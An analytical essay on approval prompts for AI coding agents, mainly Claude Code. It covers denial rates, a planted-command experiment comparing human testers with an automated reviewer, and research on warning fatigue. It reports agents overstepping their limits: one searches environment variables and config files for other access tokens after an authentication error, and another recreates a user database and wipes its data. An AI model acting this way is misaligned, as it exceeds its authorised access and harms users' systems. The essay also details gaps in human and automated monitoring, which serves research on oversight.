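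The figures are weaker evidence that individual users change over time. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published on 18 February 2026. Even someone who joined on the first day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. The right end of the curve therefore describes very heavy users, who may have wanted less supervision from the start, while lighter users appear only at the left end.

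Anthropic offers alternative explanations. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users gradually finding the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and this would raise the interruption rate even if they monitored the agent no more closely. The increase in interruptions is modest in any case, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

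Another result in the study is stronger evidence that the agent improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The change from 93% to 97% came with no such measure of success. The success rate is not a fully independent measure, because Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and their success. Anthropic's staff are also not typical users.

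### Who is still answering?

Automatic approval also changes which users' answers count toward the denial rate. Suppose that new and experienced users each start 1,000 sessions, and that each session without automatic approval has ten prompts. At the automatic approval rates in Anthropic's study, new users would see 8,000 prompts and experienced users 6,000. New users would account for half of the sessions but 57% of the prompts.

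The effect on the rate is small if the groups stay the same size. If new users deny 4% of their prompts and experienced users deny 2%, the combined rate is 3.1%, compared with 3.0% if both groups had seen the same number of prompts. The rate changes more when many new users join. If new users start 3,000 sessions and experienced users still start 1,000, the rate rises to 3.6%, although neither group has changed its behaviour. If new users instead deny less often than experienced users, perhaps because they can't judge a shell command, the same growth lowers the rate.

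Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of its users by then were new or returning. Comparing denial rates from those two months would largely mean comparing different people.

A change of default can have a larger effect. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the standard starting mode, first on its individual and team plans and later more widely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Prompts have become much rarer as a result, and the people who still see them are no longer ordinary users of the product. Many fall into one of these groups:

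- users who had already set a different default, or who switched to Manual mode themselves
- organisations whose administrators have turned auto mode off
- organisations with a special configuration for health data, where sessions start in Manual mode
- users of older models that auto mode does not support

Most of these users have a reason to be careful, so a denial rate from Manual mode in late 2026 would tend to be higher than the earlier 3% for the same agent. It might equally be lower if many of the remaining users never changed an old setting. Either way, the two rates would not be comparable.

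The prompts that remain in auto mode are also an unusual selection. Ask rules still force a prompt for commands that somebody has already marked as worth checking. Claude Code returns to manual approval when its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Refusals are likely to be common after so many blocks, but they would be poor evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

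Software updates can also change the denial rate. Since version 2.1.290, Claude Code has asked for permission in Manual mode before running certain forms of `ps`, a command that lists running programs, because some of them can reveal environment variables, which may contain passwords. An agent can therefore trigger more prompts without changing how it uses `ps`.

Anthropic says that since version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts in Manual mode when a developer runs it from a script without choosing a permission mode. In these runs, it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or a program approves it. Before the update, some of these runs could start in auto mode. A company that ran the same scripts before and after could see a jump in refused actions with no person involved, and those refusals don't belong in the denial rate.

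Before version 2.1.235, a bug in Claude Code could turn an objection into an approval. Pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a request to edit a file selected the option that allows such edits for the rest of the session. Anthropic says that Claude Code then approved the edit and discarded the comment.

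## Do people stop reading the prompts?

Anthropic's 97% approval rate fits two very different kinds of user. Perhaps most users have stopped reading and press "Yes" by reflex, as Anthropic believes. Or perhaps they read every prompt and nearly all the commands are fine. The approval rate cannot settle this. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and deny 30 of them:

| | Careful users | Inattentive users |
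|---|---|---|
| Prompts they judge | 1,000 | 300 |
| Unwanted commands among the 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Denials | 30 | 30 |
| Unwanted commands they approve | 0 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In the earlier formula, both columns have the same product, a × d. An experimenter can separate the two factors by planting a command that anyone who judged it would refuse. Then d is close to 100%, so the share of users who deny the command is close to a, the share who judge it.

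A planted command is also a fair test of people who skim on purpose. Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at requests such as deletions. If they do, they can safely skim and approve hundreds of harmless commands, and a 97% approval rate is nothing to worry about.

### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic reports an experiment of this kind in its August 2026 post. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

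Of the 1,053 testers, 143 denied the command, or 13.6%. Sampling error on that figure is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic compared this with auto mode's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

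| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, from 89.0% with the reviewer alone.

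This comparison is a large part of Anthropic's case for auto mode, and the company published it a week before it began making that mode the default. The post doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous they were.

It also omits how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers' result is also harder to interpret without these numbers. Their 13.6% denial rate for the dangerous prompt shows that some of them were reading if they denied 1% of the ordinary prompts, but it shows no ability to tell the two apart if they denied 13% of all prompts.

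### Fatigue within the session

Anthropic says that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same regardless of session length, so the commands planted late were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The post doesn't say how Anthropic chose the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't assign positions at random, the late group may have been less careful from the start. Suppose some testers read each prompt and get through 20 in an hour, while others click through immediately and finish 60. Only the fast clickers would reach a command planted at prompt 55. The catch rate would then be lower late in the session even if nobody's attention had changed.

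Even if the whole drop is real, it explains little of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped 179, which is 36 more than they did. The decline during the session accounts for about 4% of the 910 misses. It would account for more in real use, where a developer may answer hundreds of prompts in a day. But about 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it, and tiredness from the session can't be the main reason for that.

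### Habits from earlier prompts

The testers may already have had the habit when they arrived. In habituation, a response weakens as the same stimulus repeats. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it over three weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each weekday, participants installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that seemed unconnected to the researchers. Before each installation, they saw a warning that listed what the app could do, and about a third of the warnings included a risky permission. The analysis covers the 102 people who completed at least half of the days.

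People who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% at the end. When the researchers varied the warning's appearance for a second group, for instance with colours and animations, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

This is strong evidence for habituation because the design makes other causes unlikely. Risky warnings were common, so the participants weren't failing to notice something rare. They also understood the difference between risky and safe permissions. At the end, they rated their concern at 6.0 out of 7 for the risky ones and 2.0 for the safe ones.

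Another possible explanation is that people learned to ignore warnings because nothing bad happened when they did. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the group with varied warnings either. That supports habituation as the cause of the 21-point difference between the groups at the end. Either habituation or this kind of learning could explain the 11-point fall among people who saw varied warnings.

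Vance's statistical model allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's result. When the warning's design didn't change, each additional warning multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 0.97, so 50 warnings cut the odds to about a quarter. Anthropic's early catch rate of 17% is odds of about 0.20. A quarter of that is 0.05, or a catch rate of about 5%, which matches Anthropic's late figure. The match is partly luck, since Vance's participants saw about five warnings a day and Anthropic's testers saw all of theirs in one session. Still, the drop is about the size that habituation would produce.

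But Vance's participants began at 87% and Anthropic's testers at 17%, so habituation can explain the early misses only if it began before the session. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this question, two in the field and one using brain imaging. Habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. A tester who had dismissed thousands of update notices and cookie banners could therefore have stopped reading dialog boxes before opening Claude Code.

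Vance and colleagues tracked eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. Attention to warnings recovered partly from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

The closest match to Anthropic's experiment is an online study from 2013 that Vance and colleagues review. Participants saw a rapid series of dialog messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the contents changed. In a follow-up a year later, showing the dialog more often reduced the share who noticed to about a third of its former level. Both results are close to Anthropic's 13.6% and its fall from 17% to 5%. But the participants were online workers who had little to lose by missing the change, and Anthropic's testers may also have had little to lose.

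### Low stakes

Nothing on the test machine belonged to the testers. They were paid to work through a session, and refusing commands may make a session take longer. Some may have read the dangerous command, understood it and approved it anyway because they assumed a test environment was safe.

Research on browser warnings suggests that people often stop reading prompts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warning browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. In one, 53% of 57 participants continued to a bank's site despite the warning, but only 36% of those logging in with their own details did. In another, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

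Comparing laboratory and everyday behaviour gives a rough idea of how much low stakes might matter. In two laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants ignored Firefox's warning about website identity. When Akhawe and Felt measured real browsing, 33% of users ignored a similar warning, so people heeded it 1.5 to 3.4 times as often in real life. Multiplying Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate by the same range gives about 20% to 46%. This is a crude correction, and Firefox had also reworded its warning between the studies. But even at the top of the range, people would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

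Taking part in a study can also make people more careful. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, unlike most developers at work. Experiments don't always produce near-total approval. Yan's participants approved only 40.3% of overreach when asked about each action.

### Rare targets and long watches

The testers may also have missed the command because they had no reason to expect one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many pictures without a tool, they were quicker to answer that there was none.

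Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many of these misses are slips. Twenty people searched 1,400 pictures for tools among toys, birds, fruit and clothing, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. Many had recognised the tool just after answering "no". Users can't correct a mistaken yes to an approval prompt this way, because the command starts as soon as they give it.

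Researchers disagree about whether haste is the main reason people miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in short runs of pictures in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also led to more false alarms.

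Researchers also disagree about how far the effect extends to professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, while Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect.

Rarity alone seems too weak to explain Anthropic's result. Its testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands, which made up one in 50 prompts. Tools were equally rare in Fleck and Mitroff's hardest condition, but people without a correction key still found 69% of them.

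Much rarer targets do produce similar results. *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied a very large number of searches by players looking for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 27% is the better comparison if the testers' expectations came from everyday use, where a destructive command might appear once in several thousand prompts. The players also knew which items to look for, whereas Anthropic had not told its testers to look for dangerous commands.

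Research on attention during long watches helps less. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with a simulated radar display. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Anthropic's testers showed a much larger drop, from 17% to 5%.

The tasks also differ in that a radar signal disappears if the operator looks away, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between watchkeeping and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. A tester who approved the dangerous command could have taken as long as they liked to read it.

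### Commands that people don't understand

Reading a command carefully doesn't help someone who can't understand it. `rm -rf ~` deletes a user's home folder, but a person who has never used a command shell can't tell that from the text. Anthropic's post calls the participants "paid professional testers", but Simon Willison (2026), in a weblog entry about the post, describes a chart of the results whose caption calls them "paid developers". Developers would probably recognise a destructive command, but people who test software without writing it might not. Neither description shows how much the participants knew about the shell.

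The best-known evidence on understanding comes from phones. Android used to list an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched 25 people install apps on their own phones, and the attention results cover 24 of them:

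| Behaviour during installation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 | 17% |
| Didn't look, but knew about them | 10 | 42% |
| Didn't know the page listed permissions | 10 | 42% |

Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them said they used to look. Felt and colleagues suggest warning fatigue as a possible reason, since about 90% of apps showed a list of permissions.

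People also understood the permissions poorly. Each person in the online survey answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. One permission, which lets an app make phone calls, appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% said that it allowed calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. Most people weren't guessing at random, since 53% of all answers included at least one correct choice.

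People who had looked at permissions before scored 30%, against 19% for the rest, so paying attention does not guarantee understanding. Software developers probably understand shell commands better than phone users understood Android's labels, but how much better is unknown. If they understood them no better, careful reading would prevent few accidents.

### Warnings that people do heed

Some field evidence contradicts the idea that people ignore every security message. Akhawe and Felt used data from users who had agreed to share it with Google or Mozilla, and examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users ignored the warning and continued:

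| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page (a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings, including all four about malicious or fake sites. Those four warnings were almost always right because the browsers checked each site against a list with very few errors. Warnings about a site's identity often appear because the owner has set something up wrongly, so users learn that they can usually continue without harm.

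Users also ignored warnings more often when the identity problem was more common. In Chrome, the most common problem caused 56% of these warnings, and users ignored it 82% of the time. Expired certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) caused 18%, and users ignored those warnings 57% of the time. Users clicked past the most common problem faster, too. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue.

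Approval prompts are more like identity warnings than malware warnings. An agent's software usually shows a prompt because a command belongs to a category that needs approval, not because anything looks wrong, so most prompts are false alarms if users treat them as signs of danger. Heeding a warning is also more disruptive for an agent's user, because a developer who denies a command may hold up their own work, while someone who leaves a suspicious website loses only one page.

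Technical skill may not help much. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux users as probably more technical, yet found that they ignored Firefox's malware warnings 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. The researchers suggest that skilled users may feel more confident about taking risks, although the pattern did not hold for every warning.

Stored decisions affect these figures too, much as allow rules affect denial rates. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. That person would have ignored 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Repeated warnings may therefore explain some of the gap between how often Firefox and Chrome users ignored identity warnings.

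### Separating the explanations

None of these studies tests all three explanations at once, and each is stronger on some than on others.

| Evidence | Habituation | Rarity of danger | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's app warnings | Strong support | Ruled out, since a third of warnings were risky | Unlikely, since people could tell the risky ones apart |
| Wolfe's picture search | Not tested | Strong support | Unlikely, since people knew what to look for |
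| Felt's Android study | Some support, from people who had stopped looking | Not tested | Strong support |
| Akhawe and Felt's browser warnings | Some support, from faster clicks on common errors | Some support, since people heeded the warnings that were usually true | Not tested directly |
| Anthropic's early catch rate of 17% | Possible, if the habit began before the session | Possible | Possible |
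| Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% | Likely, if the prompt's position was random | Possible, as more safe prompts went by | Unlikely, since the reviewer did equally well on late commands |

Habituation probably explains most of the decline within a session, but the low starting rate could come from any of the three, or from low stakes. An experiment that separated them would need to vary three conditions independently:

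- **Position.** The planted command appears at a random point, either among the first few prompts or after 50.
- **Frequency of danger.** Some testers see a command they should refuse about once in ten prompts, and others see only the planted one. If rarity is the problem, the first group will catch more.
- **Explanation.** Some testers see only the command. Others also see a plain statement of its effect, such as "deletes every file in your home folder". If understanding is the problem, the statement will help even at the start of a session.

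These choices give eight combinations. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% takes about 100 people per group, so 1,053 testers would be enough to detect a drop of that size, but not subtle differences. The researchers should also count how often testers refuse harmless commands. Some testers should work on their own projects, with the planted command still unable to run.

An easier test would be to ask each person who approved the dangerous command what it would have done. Someone who can't remember the command probably didn't read it. Someone who remembers the words but not their effect didn't understand it. Someone who describes the damage correctly may have approved it because it was only a test machine. In an early browser study that Akhawe and Felt review, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked past an identity warning. When the researchers then asked a similar question,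 only one participant could tell them what the warning had said.

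## How can denials be used to find agent failures?

An agent's developer can treat each denial as a possible sign of failure and examine the action behind it. When a larger share of denials concern dangerous actions, the developer has to read fewer of them to find one. The method also depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that users deny, because reviewing denials won't reveal the dangerous actions that users approve.

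### How many denials point to danger?

The dangerous share of denials depends on three quantities:

dangerous share of denials = base rate × catch rate ÷ denial rate

At Anthropic's published denial rate of 3%, users would deny 3,000 of 100,000 approval prompts. If 0.1% of the prompts are for dangerous commands, and users catch 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, about 14 of the 3,000 denials (0.45%) concern a dangerous command. If 1% of the prompts are for dangerous commands, 136 of the denials (4.5%) do, at the same catch rate.

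The remaining denials have other causes, such as an unwanted approach or a change of plan. A random sample of 200 denials should contain about one dangerous command at the lower base rate and about nine at the higher.

Inattention is only part of the reason. If the base rate were 0.1% and users caught every dangerous command but otherwise answered as before, they would deny about 3,090 prompts. Only 3.2% of those would be for dangerous commands, because such commands are so rare.

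Denials are still a better place to look for dangerous prompts than approvals. At the lower base rate, 0.45% of denied prompts are dangerous, compared with 0.09% of approved ones, so a denied prompt is about five times as likely to be dangerous. The ratio is also about five at a base rate of 1%.

### How many dangerous actions meet a denial?

At the testers' catch rate, users approve about six dangerous commands for each one they deny (910 against 143). This ratio doesn't depend on how rare dangerous commands are. A developer who looks for dangerous commands only among the denials would therefore find about one in seven of those that reached a prompt.

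Both calculations borrow a laboratory figure for the catch rate, whereas the 3% denial rate comes from ordinary users and the two base rates are assumptions. The table keeps the denial rate at 3% and shows how much depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Dangerous share of denials, base rate 0.1% | Dangerous share of denials, base rate 1% | Dangerous commands approved for each one denied |
|---|---|---|---|
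| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.17% | 1.7% | 19 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.45% | 4.5% | 6.4 |
| 46% (top of the rough range for real stakes) | 1.5% | 15% | 1.2 |

Even in the most favourable row, most denials are unrelated to danger and users approve more than half of the dangerous commands. A developer would have to search the approvals to find the dangerous commands that users missed. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the developer would have to read about 1,100 approvals for each missed command at a base rate of 0.1%, or about 110 at a base rate of 1%.

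### A test set built from denials

Denials are more useful as a source of cases to examine than as a count. When Anthropic tested auto mode's automated reviewer, for example, it collected 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Each came from a session in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

Anthropic says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. By the arithmetic above, collecting 52 dangerous commands from denials alone would take about 380,000 prompts at a base rate of 0.1%, and somebody would have to sort through roughly 11,500 denials. Anthropic's employees may be more careful than the testers, and the later flags added cases too, so the real effort was probably smaller.

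The automated reviewer let through 17% of the 52 actions in the set, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The set also leaves out failures that an employee approved or that never raised a prompt, unless somebody noticed them later. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Much of a search like this raises no prompt even in Manual mode, so the user would have nothing to deny.

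Denials probably under-represent dangerous actions that are hard to recognise. In another case from the log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A user who didn't remember the exact name could easily approve that command.

This selection can make the reviewer look better than it is. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the reviewer blocked 96% of the commands that testers had denied, but only 88% of those they had approved. A test set built only from the denials would have shown a 4% miss rate, but the reviewer missed 11% of all the planted commands. The set of 52 includes cases that were flagged later, which reduces this bias. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, so the remaining bias is unknown.

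All 52 cases also come from Anthropic's staff. The company doesn't report how many denials it searched to find them, so readers can't use the set to tell what share of denials concern dangerous actions.

### Objections in recorded sessions

Users also object in the chat, often after the agent has finished its turn, and a permission log doesn't contain those objections. In 2026, three research teams used models to search recorded coding sessions for such objections.

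The September 2026 release of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish them. A model labels each user message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something is broken, or none of these, based on the message and the conversation before it. A rejection is a refusal, such as "undo that", that doesn't give a specific fix.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release. A model read each whole session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes and discarded the rest because the quoted messages did not support them. In about 39% of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged conduct that the developer never visibly objected to. A model used to interpret denials is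 likely to raise similar false alarms.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. It used a model to list every action that the real user had corrected, objected to or reverted, and assumed that the user accepted any action they did not object to.

| Study | What counts as an objection | Treatment of denied tool calls | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | A correction, rejection or failure report in a user message | No separate category; some probably count as interruptions | 45.7% of turns, plus interruptions in 4.5% |
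| Tang and colleagues | An episode with visible correction or pushback in the chat | Excluded if the user said nothing | 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line agents, 13 in code editors |
| Kim and colleagues | An action the user corrected, objected to or reverted | In the same list as spoken objections | No rate, because the team chose sessions with at least one objection |

The 45.7% figure combines all three kinds of message, so it does not measure how often users reject work outright. None of the studies gives a rate for denied tool calls. In Claude Code, a "No" without a comment stops the turn, so in a recording it would look much like an interruption.

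Rejected plans provide some evidence that this happens. Claude Code uses a tool call to present a finished plan for approval. According to *SWE-chat*, this call was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. By a rough estimate from the published totals, between a third and a half of the 2,966 such calls in the release ended in an interruption. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans falls within that range, so the interruptions probably include many rejected plans.

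The rates also depend heavily on how an objection is defined. About 70% of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions come from SWE-chat's first release. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in these sessions, whereas SWE-chat reported pushback in 41% of turns in that release, about eight times as often. Part of the difference is that one episode can include several messages. SWE-chat also counts a change of direction by the user as a correction, while Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns that had some negative effect on the developer.

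Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. On 100 messages that people had labelled, the labelling model in *SWE-chat* chose the right one of the four labels 67 times and correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79 times.

### What the objections are about

Most spoken objections, like most denials, are not about danger. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.3% of episodes and had acted beyond the request in 10.2%. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Some damage to code or systems occurred in 8.5%, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes. Their model was least accurate at labeling damage severity, where it agreed with experts 64% of the time, so the boundary between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain.

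These figures describe damage that had already happened, whereas a denial can prevent damage. In one of the 11 severe cases, a developer wanted to add passwordless login. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that recreated the database of user accounts, and the developer complained that earlier user data was gone. This failure appears in the chat because the damage was too obvious to miss, but it would appear in a permission log only if the developer had refused the change.

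Chats also miss some failures. Developers may fix a small bug without objecting in the chat, so Tang and colleagues expect their data to cover overreach and broken instructions better than minor coding errors. *SWE-chat* includes only sessions linked to committed code, so it leaves out those where the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, which probably include some of the worst failures.

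A recorded objection can also become a test for other agents. In one session that Kim and colleagues used, the agent began editing code, and the user rejected the edit and asked for a new branch first. The team turned this into a requirement that the changes stay on a new branch, which any later agent can meet or fail. If the log had recorded only a denied edit, a reader could have concluded that the edit was wrong.

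The team then replayed the 89 sessions with simulated users. One agent was told to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to, and another was told to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, judged by how much of the task it completed and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The objections therefore contained usable information about what these users wanted. But the simulated users were based on the same recordings as the instructions, so the result doesn't show that avoiding those actions would please real users on new tasks.

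### Correcting the denial signal

The easiest correction is to count only human decisions, which an analyst can do by filtering the log on Claude Code's `source` field or its Codex counterpart. The analyst also has to exclude scripted runs, where saved rules can appear as live answers. Counting this way removes blocks by deny rules from the rate, but those blocks may still reveal a bad attempt, so it makes sense to count them separately. It is unclear whether Anthropic filtered its published approval rates this way.

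Grouping similar prompts makes denial rates less sensitive to changes in the mix of prompts. The most useful ways to group them are by kind of action, user experience and position in the session. Anthropic has split automatic approvals and interruptions by user experience, and its testers' catch rate by position in the session. Detecting a rise in the denial rate from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 prompts in each period being compared. Ten kinds of action, three levels of experience and three positions make 90 groups, which would need nearly 480,000 prompts per period. A large vendor can collect that many, but most companies that use agents can't, and would have to group by only one or two of the three.

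The message a user sends with a denial can show whether the command was dangerous or the user just wanted a different approach. Claude Code's decision log omits this message, so an analyst needs the session transcript, which may contain private code and passwords. If the user only answers "No", their next message may give the reason. Borovkov and colleagues read 700 rejected customer support suggestions to find the reasons, and the session studies use models to do similar work on chat messages. Reading 300 denials at two minutes each takes ten hours and is enough to estimate the share of each reason to within about six percentage points. Finding dangerous commands takes far more reading, since 300 denials would contain only one or two at a base rate of 0.1%.

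Recording how long users take to decide can reveal approvals given without review. A user who approves a long command a third of a second after it appears can't have read it. Claude Code's optional tracing measures this delay, and Akhawe and Felt used a similar measure for browser warnings. A long delay is harder to interpret because the user may have left the desk.

Fast answers put an upper limit on the share of commands that users judged. If 60% of answers come too fast for the user to have judged the command, users judged at most 40% of commands. If they denied 3% of all commands, they denied at least 7.5% of the ones they judged. The method takes little work where timing data already exist, but employees may dislike having their reaction times monitored.

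Planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, is the only one of these methods that estimates the catch rate directly. Testing people at work would interrupt them, and their employer would have to tell them in advance that tests occur. Users who know this might approve a real dangerous command because they mistake it for a test. Frequent tests could also change the behaviour they measure by making users deny more harmless commands, just as more frequent targets led to more false alarms in Wolfe's picture searches.

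About 180 planted prompts are enough to estimate a catch rate near 14% to within five percentage points. A company with 50 developers who each see 50 prompts a day could reach that number in about three weeks by planting one in every 200 prompts.

The company can then use the catch rate to estimate how many dangerous commands users missed. Suppose it finds three dangerous commands among its denials and estimates a catch rate of 15%. The agents probably attempted about 20, of which users approved 17. Three is a small sample, so chance alone could put the true number of attempts anywhere from about 4 to 58. The estimate also assumes that real dangerous commands are as easy to recognise as the planted ones. If the planted commands are blatant, such as deleting a home folder, and the real ones are subtler, such as cancelling the wrong job, users will catch a smaller share of the real ones and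 the estimate will be too low.

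## What does rubber-stamping do to safety?

An approval prompt is also a barrier between the agent's proposal and the user's files, and a dangerous command that the user approves goes on to run. For lasting harm to get past the prompt, the agent has to propose something dangerous, the user has to approve it, and nobody can be able to undo the result. Multiplying these gives a rough count:

lasting harms = prompts shown × base rate × share of dangerous actions approved × share of results that nobody can undo

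Rubber-stamping raises only the third term. The fourth depends on backups and saved versions, and there is some evidence about its size. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Among reports with a clear outcome, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so the permanent share of all such mistakes should be below 40%.

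### An illustration

Suppose a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day, and 1 in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. If the developer approves 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, one gets through about every 12 working days. The table varies the approval share and keeps the prompt count and danger rate, which are both invented, fixed.

| Who answers | Dangerous commands approved | Days between dangerous approvals | Days between lasting losses, if 40% are permanent |
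|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every command runs) | 100% | 10 | 25 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 10.5 | 26 |
| All testers | 86.4% | 12 | 29 |
| Top of the rough range for real stakes | 54% | 19 | 46 |

The testers' level of care delays the next dangerous approval by less than two days compared with no review at all.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is a guess and probably too high. At that rate, a company with 50 such developers would have about four dangerous approvals a day and a permanent loss on most days, which its managers would notice. Either dangerous commands are rarer, or most of them do no damage. At 1 in 10,000, the developer would approve a dangerous command about once every 116 working days.

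Multiplying the terms also assumes that they are independent. Practitioners say they check deletions most carefully. If so, the commands they approve with little scrutiny may be easier to undo than average. But some harm is both hard to spot and impossible to reverse, even with a backup. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, the affected user never noticed the harm, typically because an attacker had silently copied passwords or keys.

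Developers also cannot count on reviewing the finished code to catch what they missed when approving actions. Wu and colleagues point out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every changed line and find nothing wrong, even though the agent had emptied a database while working.

### Approvals in the damage reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from issues that users filed on GitHub. Of these, 158 record confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

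User review was a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. The researchers labelled 80 of these "auto-approved" and 31 "uninformative approval", so six must carry both labels.

The "auto-approved" label covers users who had switched to bypass mode or its equivalent in other products, so nobody rubber-stamped individual commands in those sessions. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice to fatigue, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. If they are right, approval fatigue does more harm by leading people to turn prompts off than by making them approve prompts carelessly. However, the reports are better evidence of which setting people used than of why they chose it, and some may simply have trusted the agent.

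Neither label fits people who approve a plainly dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. They may not remember it or be reluctant to report it, so the 105 could be an undercount.

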